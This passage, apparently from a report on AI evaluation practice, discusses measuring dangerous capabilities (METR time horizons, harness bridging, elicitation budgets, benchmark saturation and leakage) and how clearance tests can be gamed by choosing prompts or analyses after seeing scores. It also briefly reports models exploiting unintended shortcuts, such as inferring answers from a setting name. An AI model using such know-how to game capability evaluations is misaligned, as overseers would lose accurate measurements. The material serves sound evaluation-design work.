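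To measure how much the software contributed, METR ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, each with both systems. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
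| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

METR then compared each model's scores on the old tasks, task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR attributes this to Vivaria's prompts and tools eliciting slightly more of those two models' capability. Both are OpenAI models and the other three are Anthropic's, so Vivaria may suit OpenAI's models better, but two models are too few to establish that.

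No single conversion factor would work for all these results. The apparent effect on o3's horizon was a 17% fall on the old tasks and a 3% rise on the new ones. A small change in success rate can also produce a much larger change in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. GPT-4o's horizon falls in that range, so a small drop in its success rate could cut its horizon by a third.

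### A mistake in the analysis

On 3 March 2026 METR revised its horizons again without running any new tests. Its statistical model gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The software is meant to find the *h* and β that best fit each AI model's results, but it was also subtracting a penalty based on β² (regularisation), which favoured flatter curves than the data supported.

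Most tasks are short or of medium length, and they determine the curve at those lengths. A strong model's curve crosses 50% at longer lengths, so flattening it lengthens the model's horizon. Flattening tends to shorten the horizons of weak models. When METR removed the penalty that flattened the curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

METR then tried other reasonable analyses on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

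| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| The same slope β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard method, with a correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard method, using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and corrected human times | 5 h 20 min |

The shared slope best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian found the same in October 2026, with the shared slope outperforming METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. So the analysis that predicts better gives a horizon about 30% shorter.

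By contrast, horizons rose by 28% to 47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) when the analysis took account of people who attempted a task and failed. METR leaves those attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any of ErnestScribbler's variations, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon estimate.

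Clearance depends on a single horizon estimate. If a plan cleared models with an estimated horizon below ten hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would fail under the standard method and pass under every other analysis in the table. A developer could defend any of the four analyses on technical grounds after seeing the result, so the parties need to agree on the analysis code, as well as the tasks, before the run.

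### Why the estimates loosen near the top

The standard method gives Claude Opus 4.6 a slope of about 0.59 and a modelled 37% chance of success on a task that takes a person 30 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite. For a model with the same slope and a one-hour horizon, the chance at 30 hours would be about 12%. Testers can observe most of the decline in the weaker model's success rate, but they have to infer much of the stronger model's decline from the shape of the curve.

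A better record can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Individual tasks also carry more weight near the top. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 using only private tasks is 40% lower, mainly because it leaves out five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The success rate on one of them rose from 0% with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, to 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, since METR had measured times for only five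 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. A clearance test has to rule out dangerous values, so the upper end matters most. On that interval, testers could not clear the model against any threshold below 66 hours, and the argument over whether its horizon is 8 or 12 hours would not change that.

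In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a similar problem with a set of 37 benchmarks on which the model answers without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which made the same kind of curve fit less well.

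METR published its latest revision, with new measurements, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. People now do some of the grading that software used to do. An evaluation plan that made the same change would have to compare the graders as well as the tasks.

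### Running a bridging study

In a bridging study, the parties first agree on the models, the number of attempts and the largest shift they will accept. The testers then alternate between the old and new versions of the test, so that a server fault or an unannounced model update affects both. Finally, they compare the results task by task.

Suppose testers in the invented plan try two harnesses on the model they want to clear. The old harness cuts off long command outputs, and the new one shows them in full. With the old harness, the model solves 28 of 200 tasks, below the limit of 30. With the new one, it solves 14 tasks that it had failed and fails four that it had solved, for a total of 38.

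| | Solved with new harness | Failed with new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with old harness | 24 | 4 |
| Failed with old harness | 14 | 158 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 18 tasks whose result changed. Agents often get different results from identical runs, so some tasks would change even if the two harnesses were equally good. In that case each changed task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is 1.5%. Doubling it, to include results just as lopsided in the other direction, gives the *p*-value:

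2 × (3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ = 0.031

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, so the new harness probably raises the model's score. The best estimate of the rise is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about one to nine.

If the testers compared 28 out of 200 with 38 out of 200 as though the two runs used different tasks, the *p*-value would be about 0.18 and they might dismiss the gap as noise. Pairing the results helps because both runs share the same easy and hard tasks. METR similarly notes that comparisons between models' horizons are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves because the models' results are correlated.

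The model loses its clearance, since 38 is well above 30. Before accepting the new score, the testers should read the transcripts of all 18 changed tasks. If the fuller outputs exposed the hidden text, the score is too high, and the testers should repair the harness and rerun all 200 tasks. They shouldn't just subtract the suspicious successes, because that would repeat the mistake of checking only one side of the results. If the model used the extra output to find a way in, an attacker could do the same, and the old score was too low.

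Withholding clearance shouldn't depend on the *p*-value. If the new harness had gained five tasks and lost two, the total would be 31 and the *p*-value 0.45. The testers couldn't say which harness was better, but they would have one score on each side of the limit and would be tempted to report the lower one. The plan can prevent this by stating that the higher score counts when testers run two valid versions on the model under test. That rule can't increase false clearance, but it makes clearance harder for safe models. If the two versions give different results on 9% of tasks, as here, a model at 15% would be cleared about 40% of the time instead of 55%.

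### Setting the acceptable shift

McNemar's test is designed to detect a difference. Testers who want to replace a harness need evidence that any fall in scores is small, and a high *p*-value doesn't provide it. Suppose a new harness passes three tasks that the old one failed, and fails nine that the old one passed. The *p*-value is 0.15, so the difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of almost six percentage points. The acceptance limit in the model clause for a harness upgrade avoids this problem.

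The testers also have to decide which success rate to compare. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The testers can measure a new harness's effect on the same 200 tasks very precisely by running them many times. They learn less about its effect on other break-ins, because the 200 may include unusually many tasks with long outputs. The invented plan defines the true success rate over an endless supply of similar tasks, so its bridging study should treat its tasks as a sample from that supply.

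Testers can average the old-to-new difference for each task over all models and attempts, and analyse the 200 averages. METR used the same basic method, a paired *t*-test, for its move to Inspect. Under the model clause, a harmless upgrade has a 70% chance of passing only if the 1,200 pairs of attempts, six for each task, are independent. But a harness that breaks one simulated network will probably lower the score of every model that attempts it. If the differences on the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 pairs give as much information as 800 independent ones, and the chance of passing falls to about 56%.

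### Which models to bridge on

When METR compared its two systems, GPT-4o's measured time horizon was a third shorter on Inspect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was a third longer. Testing only one of these models would have been misleading, so a bridging study needs several models, from more than one developer.

It should include the newest model the testers can get, since that model is likely to be the most similar to the next one. More capable models are not necessarily more reliable. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

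The model under test is the most informative one to use, because testers need to know how it responds to the change. But somebody may want to influence that model's result. It is therefore sensible to decide on the upgrade using older models before the scored run, then run both versions on the new model as a check and count the higher score.

### Carrying over the threshold or the score

After an upgrade that raises scores, a developer may argue that the 20% threshold should rise too. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the threshold was chosen.

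Experts may have derived the threshold from the threat, for instance by judging that an unskilled attacker becomes dangerous with a tool that works one time in five. In that case the threshold should not change, because the new harness only gives a better measurement of how often the tool works. A model that solves 38 tasks doesn't get clearance.

They may instead have derived the threshold from a model. Suppose they watched beginners work with an older AI model, decided that it gave just enough help to be dangerous, and set the threshold at its score of 40 out of 200. That score was measured on the old harness, so the testers should rerun the older model on the new one. If it solves 16 tasks it had failed and fails four it had solved, its score becomes 52 out of 200, or 26%. With a threshold of 26%, the limit for clearance would be 41 successes, and the model with 38 would pass.

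The decision then depends on a rise that the testers measured on one model with 200 pairs of attempts. The lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for that rise is only 2.4 points. Adding 2.4 points to the old threshold gives 22.4% and a limit of 34, so the model, with 38, fails. A cautious plan would specify the lower end before anyone runs the older model, because the two calculations lead to opposite decisions.

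Evaluators could instead leave the threshold unchanged and subtract the reference models' average rise from the new model's score. METR's comparison is another reason to distrust such corrections, because the software change seemed to affect some models more than others.

### When old models are gone

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model call tools, and still others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR ran two models on the new tasks with the old software just before their developers withdrew them.

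METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to cover the years since 2019. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, even though the estimate for the period since 2023 had dropped from 165 days to 131. The long-run figure probably looks stable partly because its earliest points had not changed.

An evaluation plan can reduce the problem by requiring developers to give notice before they retire a reference model, so that testers have time to run it on any new version of the evaluation. Testers should also keep every transcript and final answer, so that if only the scoring changes, they can rescore the stored attempts without access to the model. A new harness or prompt requires new attempts. Models with public weights are therefore useful references, because testers can keep their own copies, though they also have to preserve the software that runs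 them.

When no model has taken both the first and the latest version, testers can link the two through an intermediate version, for example by comparing versions one and two on one group of models and versions two and three on another. The errors from the two comparisons accumulate. With 1,200 independent pairs, each comparison cannot rule out a fall about 1.5 points larger than the one observed. For two linked comparisons the figure is about 2.1 points, so even if neither showed any change, the testers could not rule out a total fall of two points. They would need twice as many pairs in each comparison to match the precision of a direct one.

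If the parties can't link the new scores to the old ones, they have a new test. They can still use a threshold derived from the threat, but they should check that the new tasks represent that threat as well as the old ones did. If the threshold was derived from an old model's score, it no longer applies, and nobody should clear a model on the new test until the parties have agreed on another.

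## Revising the plan when elicitation methods improve

Elicitation has no natural end point, because testers can always try another prompt or allow a larger computing budget. If the parties fix the elicitation methods in the plan, testers can compare this year's scores with last year's, but they may clear a model that would perform far better for an attacker with newer tools.

If the parties leave elicitation open, testers can stop when the score suits them. Suppose a model has a true success rate of exactly 20% with each of ten prompts. Testers who run the 200 break-in tasks with one prompt after another, and stop at the first score of 30 or less, would clear the model about 36% of the time, compared with 4.3% for a single prompt. The 36% figure assumes independent results and would be somewhat lower if the testers used the same tasks for every prompt.

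### How much elicitation adds

The clearest recent evidence concerns computing budgets, which testers usually count in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. When the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, models solved about an additional 8% of AISI's tasks.

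AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Under the invented plan, that model would almost certainly be cleared on the small budget and refused clearance on the large one. If its score rose evenly with each doubling of the budget, it would cross the 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. Cost is a weak reason for choosing the small budget. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, so 200 would cost about $2,000.

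Newer models gain more from extra compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A frozen budget therefore understates the capabilities of new models more than those of old ones, which weakens the case for freezing it to keep results comparable.

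The gains from extra tokens vary a great deal by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models more tokens than testers usually allow on five public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
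| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because token budgets were already large, since AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Letting models submit further answers also raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark.

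AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a broader figure that often appears in discussions of elicitation. It states that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computation used to train it. AISI's index of articles, *Science of Evaluations*, dates the post to 16 July 2025. The post cites no source for the figure, but the numbers very likely come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023).

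Davidson and colleagues collected published results for techniques such as web browsing and step-by-step reasoning, and ran no experiments themselves. They looked for cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it. In one case, a second model picked the best of 100 candidate answers to each mathematics problem. With this technique, a small version of GPT-3 outscored a version that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique helped at least as much as that increase in training computation.

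Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, so five and twenty are not the two ends of a range. Davidson and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to report the benchmarks that make their methods look good. The evidence is old too, and developers have since trained their models to reason step by step, so today's scores already include part of the gain. The figure is a good reason to take elicitation seriously, but the parties can't use it to decide how large a margin to leave, because there is no established way to convert a multiple of training compute into a success rate at simulated break-ins.

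### Separate tasks for tuning and scoring

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out a procedure for elicitation in its July 2026 guidance, which builds on a January draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Testers divide their tasks into three sets:

- An exploratory set of two to five tasks, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
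- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score once tuning is over.

No task may appear in more than one set, and testers should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. They record every change with its reason and effect, including the settings they rejected. The guidance formally leaves out tests of agents, such as the break-in test, but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

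The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and considers the absolute size of the sets more important. For example, if the parties had only 200 break-in tasks and kept 50 for scoring, the limit for clearance would be 5 successes. A model with a true success rate of 10% would then be cleared 62% of the time, compared with 99% when testers score all 200. The parties would do better to keep all 200 tasks for scoring and write another 100 for practice.

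The sets must not overlap because choosing the best prompt also selects for luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points, about what one would expect with 180 tasks and a success rate of 20%. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

inflation = 1.54 × 3 points = 4.6 points

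The inflation is 1.7 points with two prompts and 7.5 with 100. It is smaller if the prompts tend to succeed on the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the inflation from ten prompts is 3.3 points. Running the winning prompt on new tasks removes the inflation, because those tasks were not used to choose it.

This bias makes a clearance decision more cautious, because a higher score makes clearance harder to get. But if testers ran ten prompts on the 200 scored tasks and counted the highest score, they would almost never clear even a model with a 15% success rate, because it would have to score 30 or less with all ten prompts.

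The same bias makes comparisons between models misleading. If testers try ten prompts on a new model and one on an old model of equal ability, the new one looks 4.6 percentage points better. The bias can also lead to false clearance when the threshold comes from an older model's score. If that model's true rate is 20% but testers report 24.6%, the clearance limit rises from 30 successes to 38, and a new model with a true rate of 20% gets clearance about 40% of the time.

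Separate sets also help testers notice a prompt that is fitted too closely to the practice tasks. Hints that suit those tasks might mislead the model on others, which would lower the final score and make clearance too easy. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) treats a practice score well above the test score as a warning sign and suggests checking whether a less closely fitted prompt does better on the test.

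Testers should not demand strong evidence before adopting a prompt. Suppose they adopt one only if it raises the practice score by at least five points, as in the earlier list of foreseeable changes. If there are 100 practice tasks and the new prompt changes the result on 10% of them, a prompt that really adds five points would fall short of the threshold more than 40% of the time. For clearance, it is safer to use whichever prompt scores highest on the practice tasks, even if its lead may be luck.

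Testers can make these changes and still compare results over time. The Network recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find a model's best performance. Testers can also run the old prompt and report its score separately. If the computing budget changes, they don't need a second run. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so one run at 50 million tokens also gives an estimate of the score at 2.5 million.

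### Fixed effort

The simplest rule is to fix the amount of work, as the invented plan does with ten days of tuning and a set computing budget per attempt. Nobody can then stop early because they like the score, and every developer knows in advance how much work is required. But the fixed amount goes out of date as models become able to use larger budgets, and the rule ignores the quality of the ideas tried during the ten days.

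Published frameworks tend to specify how good elicitation must be rather than how long it must last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) asked researchers to show that they could not get dangerous results even with enough resources to stand in for a realistic attacker. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of developers. Such standards keep up with new methods, but "state-of-the-art" is open to the same abuse as "suitable prompting".

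AISI describes a more precise method for setting budgets, which Irregular proposed, based on the cost per success. Very small budgets produce few successes and very large ones spend tokens on hopeless attempts, so testers look for the budget in between that uses the fewest tokens per success. This makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can set the budget too low for clearance. In AISI's illustration, a success takes 40 million tokens at the small budget (2 million divided by 5%) and up to 167 million at the large one. The small budget is better by this measure, but testing at that budget would miss the danger.

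### Stopping when further effort adds little

A plan can instead require testers to continue until further effort no longer improves the model's results. METR proposed a version in which testers sort the model's failures by cause. Spurious failures, such as those caused by a refusal or a badly formatted prompt, are easy to fix and have little to do with ability. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR calls it a trade-off when a fix helps on one kind of task and hurts on another.

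Under METR's rules, testers first fix spurious failures on the practice tasks. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. In the scored run, they repair any remaining spurious failures or count those attempts as successes. A third party then reads the transcripts to check that the testers classified each failure correctly. METR described these rules as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

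The rule adapts to each model, and counting spurious failures as successes removes the benefit of leaving a bug in place. The rule's weakness is that a score also stops rising when testers run out of ideas. Testers who want clearance could try a few weak prompts and declare that progress had ended, so the parties should agree on a list of methods that testers must try first. METR also wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to prove them wrong.

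Computing budgets lend themselves to a numerical rule. McFadyen and colleagues say that a model has weak remaining growth if its score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They measure this over the last doubling of the budget:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

They use the measure only to describe their results, but a plan could use it as a stopping rule. A gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget is about 0.3 points per doubling. With 200 tasks, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.5 points, which exceeds that threshold, so testers could stop only if the second half produced no successes. Otherwise they would double the budget and let the unfinished attempts continue.

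With no late successes in 200 attempts, the true gain from the last doubling could still be as high as 1.5 points. The rule could also become expensive. In AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than the cut-off rate at 50 million tokens. A plan therefore needs to set a maximum budget and withhold clearance if the score is still rising at that budget. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would use a similar check of whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks.

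### A margin for methods nobody has yet

Testers can't use elicitation methods that haven't been invented yet. Davidson and colleagues found that adapting a model to a new technique typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training, so many people could do it after release. They recommend a safety buffer, which means adding protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

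The EU Code, as reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, also requires developers to leave a margin for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't give a size. Anthropic's 2025 policy left headroom in case somebody modified or stole a model in the months after testing, though Anthropic conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

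Suppose the parties to the invented plan expect later methods to add up to five percentage points to the model's success rate. They would then have to show that its current rate is below 15%, which lowers the limit from 30 successes to 21. A model at 10% would get clearance about 65% of the time instead of 99%. That is a large drop to accept because of a guess, and the guess may still be too low, since extra tokens alone added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. But a margin is the only one of these rules that protects against a new method before it exists. Like the threshold, the margin should be fixed before anyone sees a score.

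### When to test again

Parties that can't predict new elicitation methods can agree to repeat the test when those methods arrive. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model's performance had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would allow, or when six months had passed, during which better elicitation methods would have accumulated. Anthropic used a fixed interval because it had no way to measure how much those methods had improved.

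The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains neither trigger. Anthropic now promises to report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly released models. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. This gives outsiders more regular information but a weaker guarantee that anyone will rerun an old model's tests with new methods.

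Other organisations use events as triggers. AISI says the developments that can prompt a test include new agent software and new elicitation methods. The EU Code calls for lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, and developers may define those points by time, computing budget or the tools a model can use. Event triggers lead to retests sooner than a fixed schedule does, but someone has to notice the event and decide that it counts. A plan could use both, with a retest every six months and an earlier one if a new method raises any reference model's score on the practice tasks by five points.

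Retests can only take clearance away, so they don't increase false clearance. But like extra modules, they give a safe model more chances to fail through bad luck. A model at 15% would pass four independent retests only 9% of the time. With 500 tasks and a limit of 84, that rises to about 60%. A developer that wants lasting clearance for a borderline model therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

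Retesting also assumes that the developer can still act on the result. The developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts, or withdraw it. If it has published the weights, anyone may already have a copy that it can't recall, so after a failed retest it can only warn people. The parties therefore need a larger margin at the first test for models whose weights will be published.

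## Replacing a benchmark that has saturated or leaked

Retesting with better methods helps only while the tasks can still distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Once they can't, testers have to replace the tasks, but the parties chose their threshold for the old ones.

### Telling saturation, leakage and broken tasks apart

A benchmark can stop working because its tasks are too easy, because the model saw them in training, or because the tasks themselves are faulty.

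| Problem | Sign | Effect on a clearance test |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Models of different ability get similar high scores, and extra effort adds nothing | No model gets clearance |
| Leakage | The model does better on tasks published before its training data ends than on similar newer ones, or recites a task | Scores are too high, so safe models miss clearance |
| Broken tasks | Strong models all fail the same tasks, or succeed in ways the authors didn't intend | Impossible tasks lead to false clearance; tasks that give away their answers prevent clearance |

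Impossible tasks do the most harm. If 20 of the 200 tasks in the invented plan are impossible and nobody notices, a model that solves 20% of the working tasks gets clearance about 15% of the time instead of 4.3%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several of these faults. OpenAI retired two hacking tests because models had saturated them, and replaced a test of AI research ability after finding problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. In a protein-binding test, some versions of the model worked out from the name of a software setting that exactly one candidate was correct. OpenAI found this clue by analysing the transcripts, and a search of the training data would have missed it.

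The comparison of old and new tasks needs a control. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 older tasks but only 12 of 100 newer ones. The gap is about 3.2 standard errors, too large to be luck, but the newer tasks may be harder. Testers can check by running an older model whose training ended before either set of tasks was released. If that model solves about the same share of both, leakage is the likelier explanation.

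### ExploitBench and its replacement

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. It covers 41 flaws, gives credit for partial progress and pools five attempts at each flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI thinks Astra's exposure to past flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

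OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that OpenAI built an internal version of the benchmark because of its contamination concerns, using 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August. The model's developer therefore chose the new tasks after seeing the score on the old ones. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both sets of results.

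| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous model) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 39.0% | 5.5% |

The 61-point gap between Astra's scores doesn't measure leakage. OpenAI describes the newer test in terms of completed attacks and doesn't mention credit for partial progress. It also warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's constraints. Sol's score fell further, by 73 points, partly because the number of steps was capped. Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

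The replacement did not change OpenAI's decision. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. It later concluded that Astra was at that level, partly because the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in well-protected software.

If the parties had agreed to clear models that scored below 50% on ExploitBench, and then let the developer swap the test, the decision on Astra would have changed from refusal, at 100%, to clearance, at 39%. OpenAI had a good reason for the swap, so a plan that relied on people to reject bad reasons would not have prevented this.

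### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles but found them too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. The puzzles also poorly represented defenders who watch for intruders.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* says a human professional needs about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also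 the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, had solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

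GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, so scores jumped from the bottom of the scale to the top. A single network is almost a single task because every run meets the same obstacles, so a model that can overcome the hardest one will probably do so nearly every time. Testers had more warning with The Last Ones because AISI also counted steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, so progress was visible before many runs succeeded.

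A large collection of separate targets has the same advantage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, so the test still has room to measure better models.

### How AISI handled its set-up error

A wrongly configured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models still had no login credentials, but AISI said they had in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The next version will separately test starting outside the network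 and starting with a foothold.

AISI published this with the result, along with other limits. The network was small, had no cloud systems or real users, and no security team was watching it. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since bigger budgets or better tools could improve the models' performance.

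The error weakens the evidence that the Astra models could have broken in from outside, but not the evidence from Sol's failures, because Sol failed even with a head start. Thesis9 does note AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. An evaluation plan could let a score low enough for clearance stand after a set-up error that can only have helped the model. If the error may have hindered the model, the testers should repeat the run before anyone uses a low score.

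### MLE-Bench, revised by its makers

OpenAI published MLE-Bench in 2024 to test whether models can solve problems from machine-learning competitions. The revised benchmark has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative original problems and replaced saturated or uninformative ones with problems from 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI also let models submit up to three solutions and see their results, and began ranking each solution against a set of strong ones. OpenAI says the new version is closer to saturation than the original but gives a clearer signal. Because the tasks, feedback and scoring all changed, converting old scores into new ones requires a bridging study.

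### What a saturated test can still show

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model can be cleared, provided the elicitation was sound. A model that can't get through a weakly defended network is unlikely to get through a strongly defended one. Testers can therefore keep a saturated test as a quick first check for smaller models. This adds almost nothing to the risk of clearing a dangerous model. For example, if a model at the dangerous level would solve 60% of the easy tasks, it has practically no chance of solving 30 or fewer out of 200.

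When a model scores near the ceiling, evaluators can no longer use the test to argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous, because real targets may be much harder than the test. Blockport reports that after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

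A clearance test can reach this point well below 100%, as in the earlier laboratory example with the 60% cut-off. TroubleshootingBench asks 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI uses a threshold of 36.4%, based on human experts' scores. Astra scored 48.4%, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test because it may be approaching saturation.

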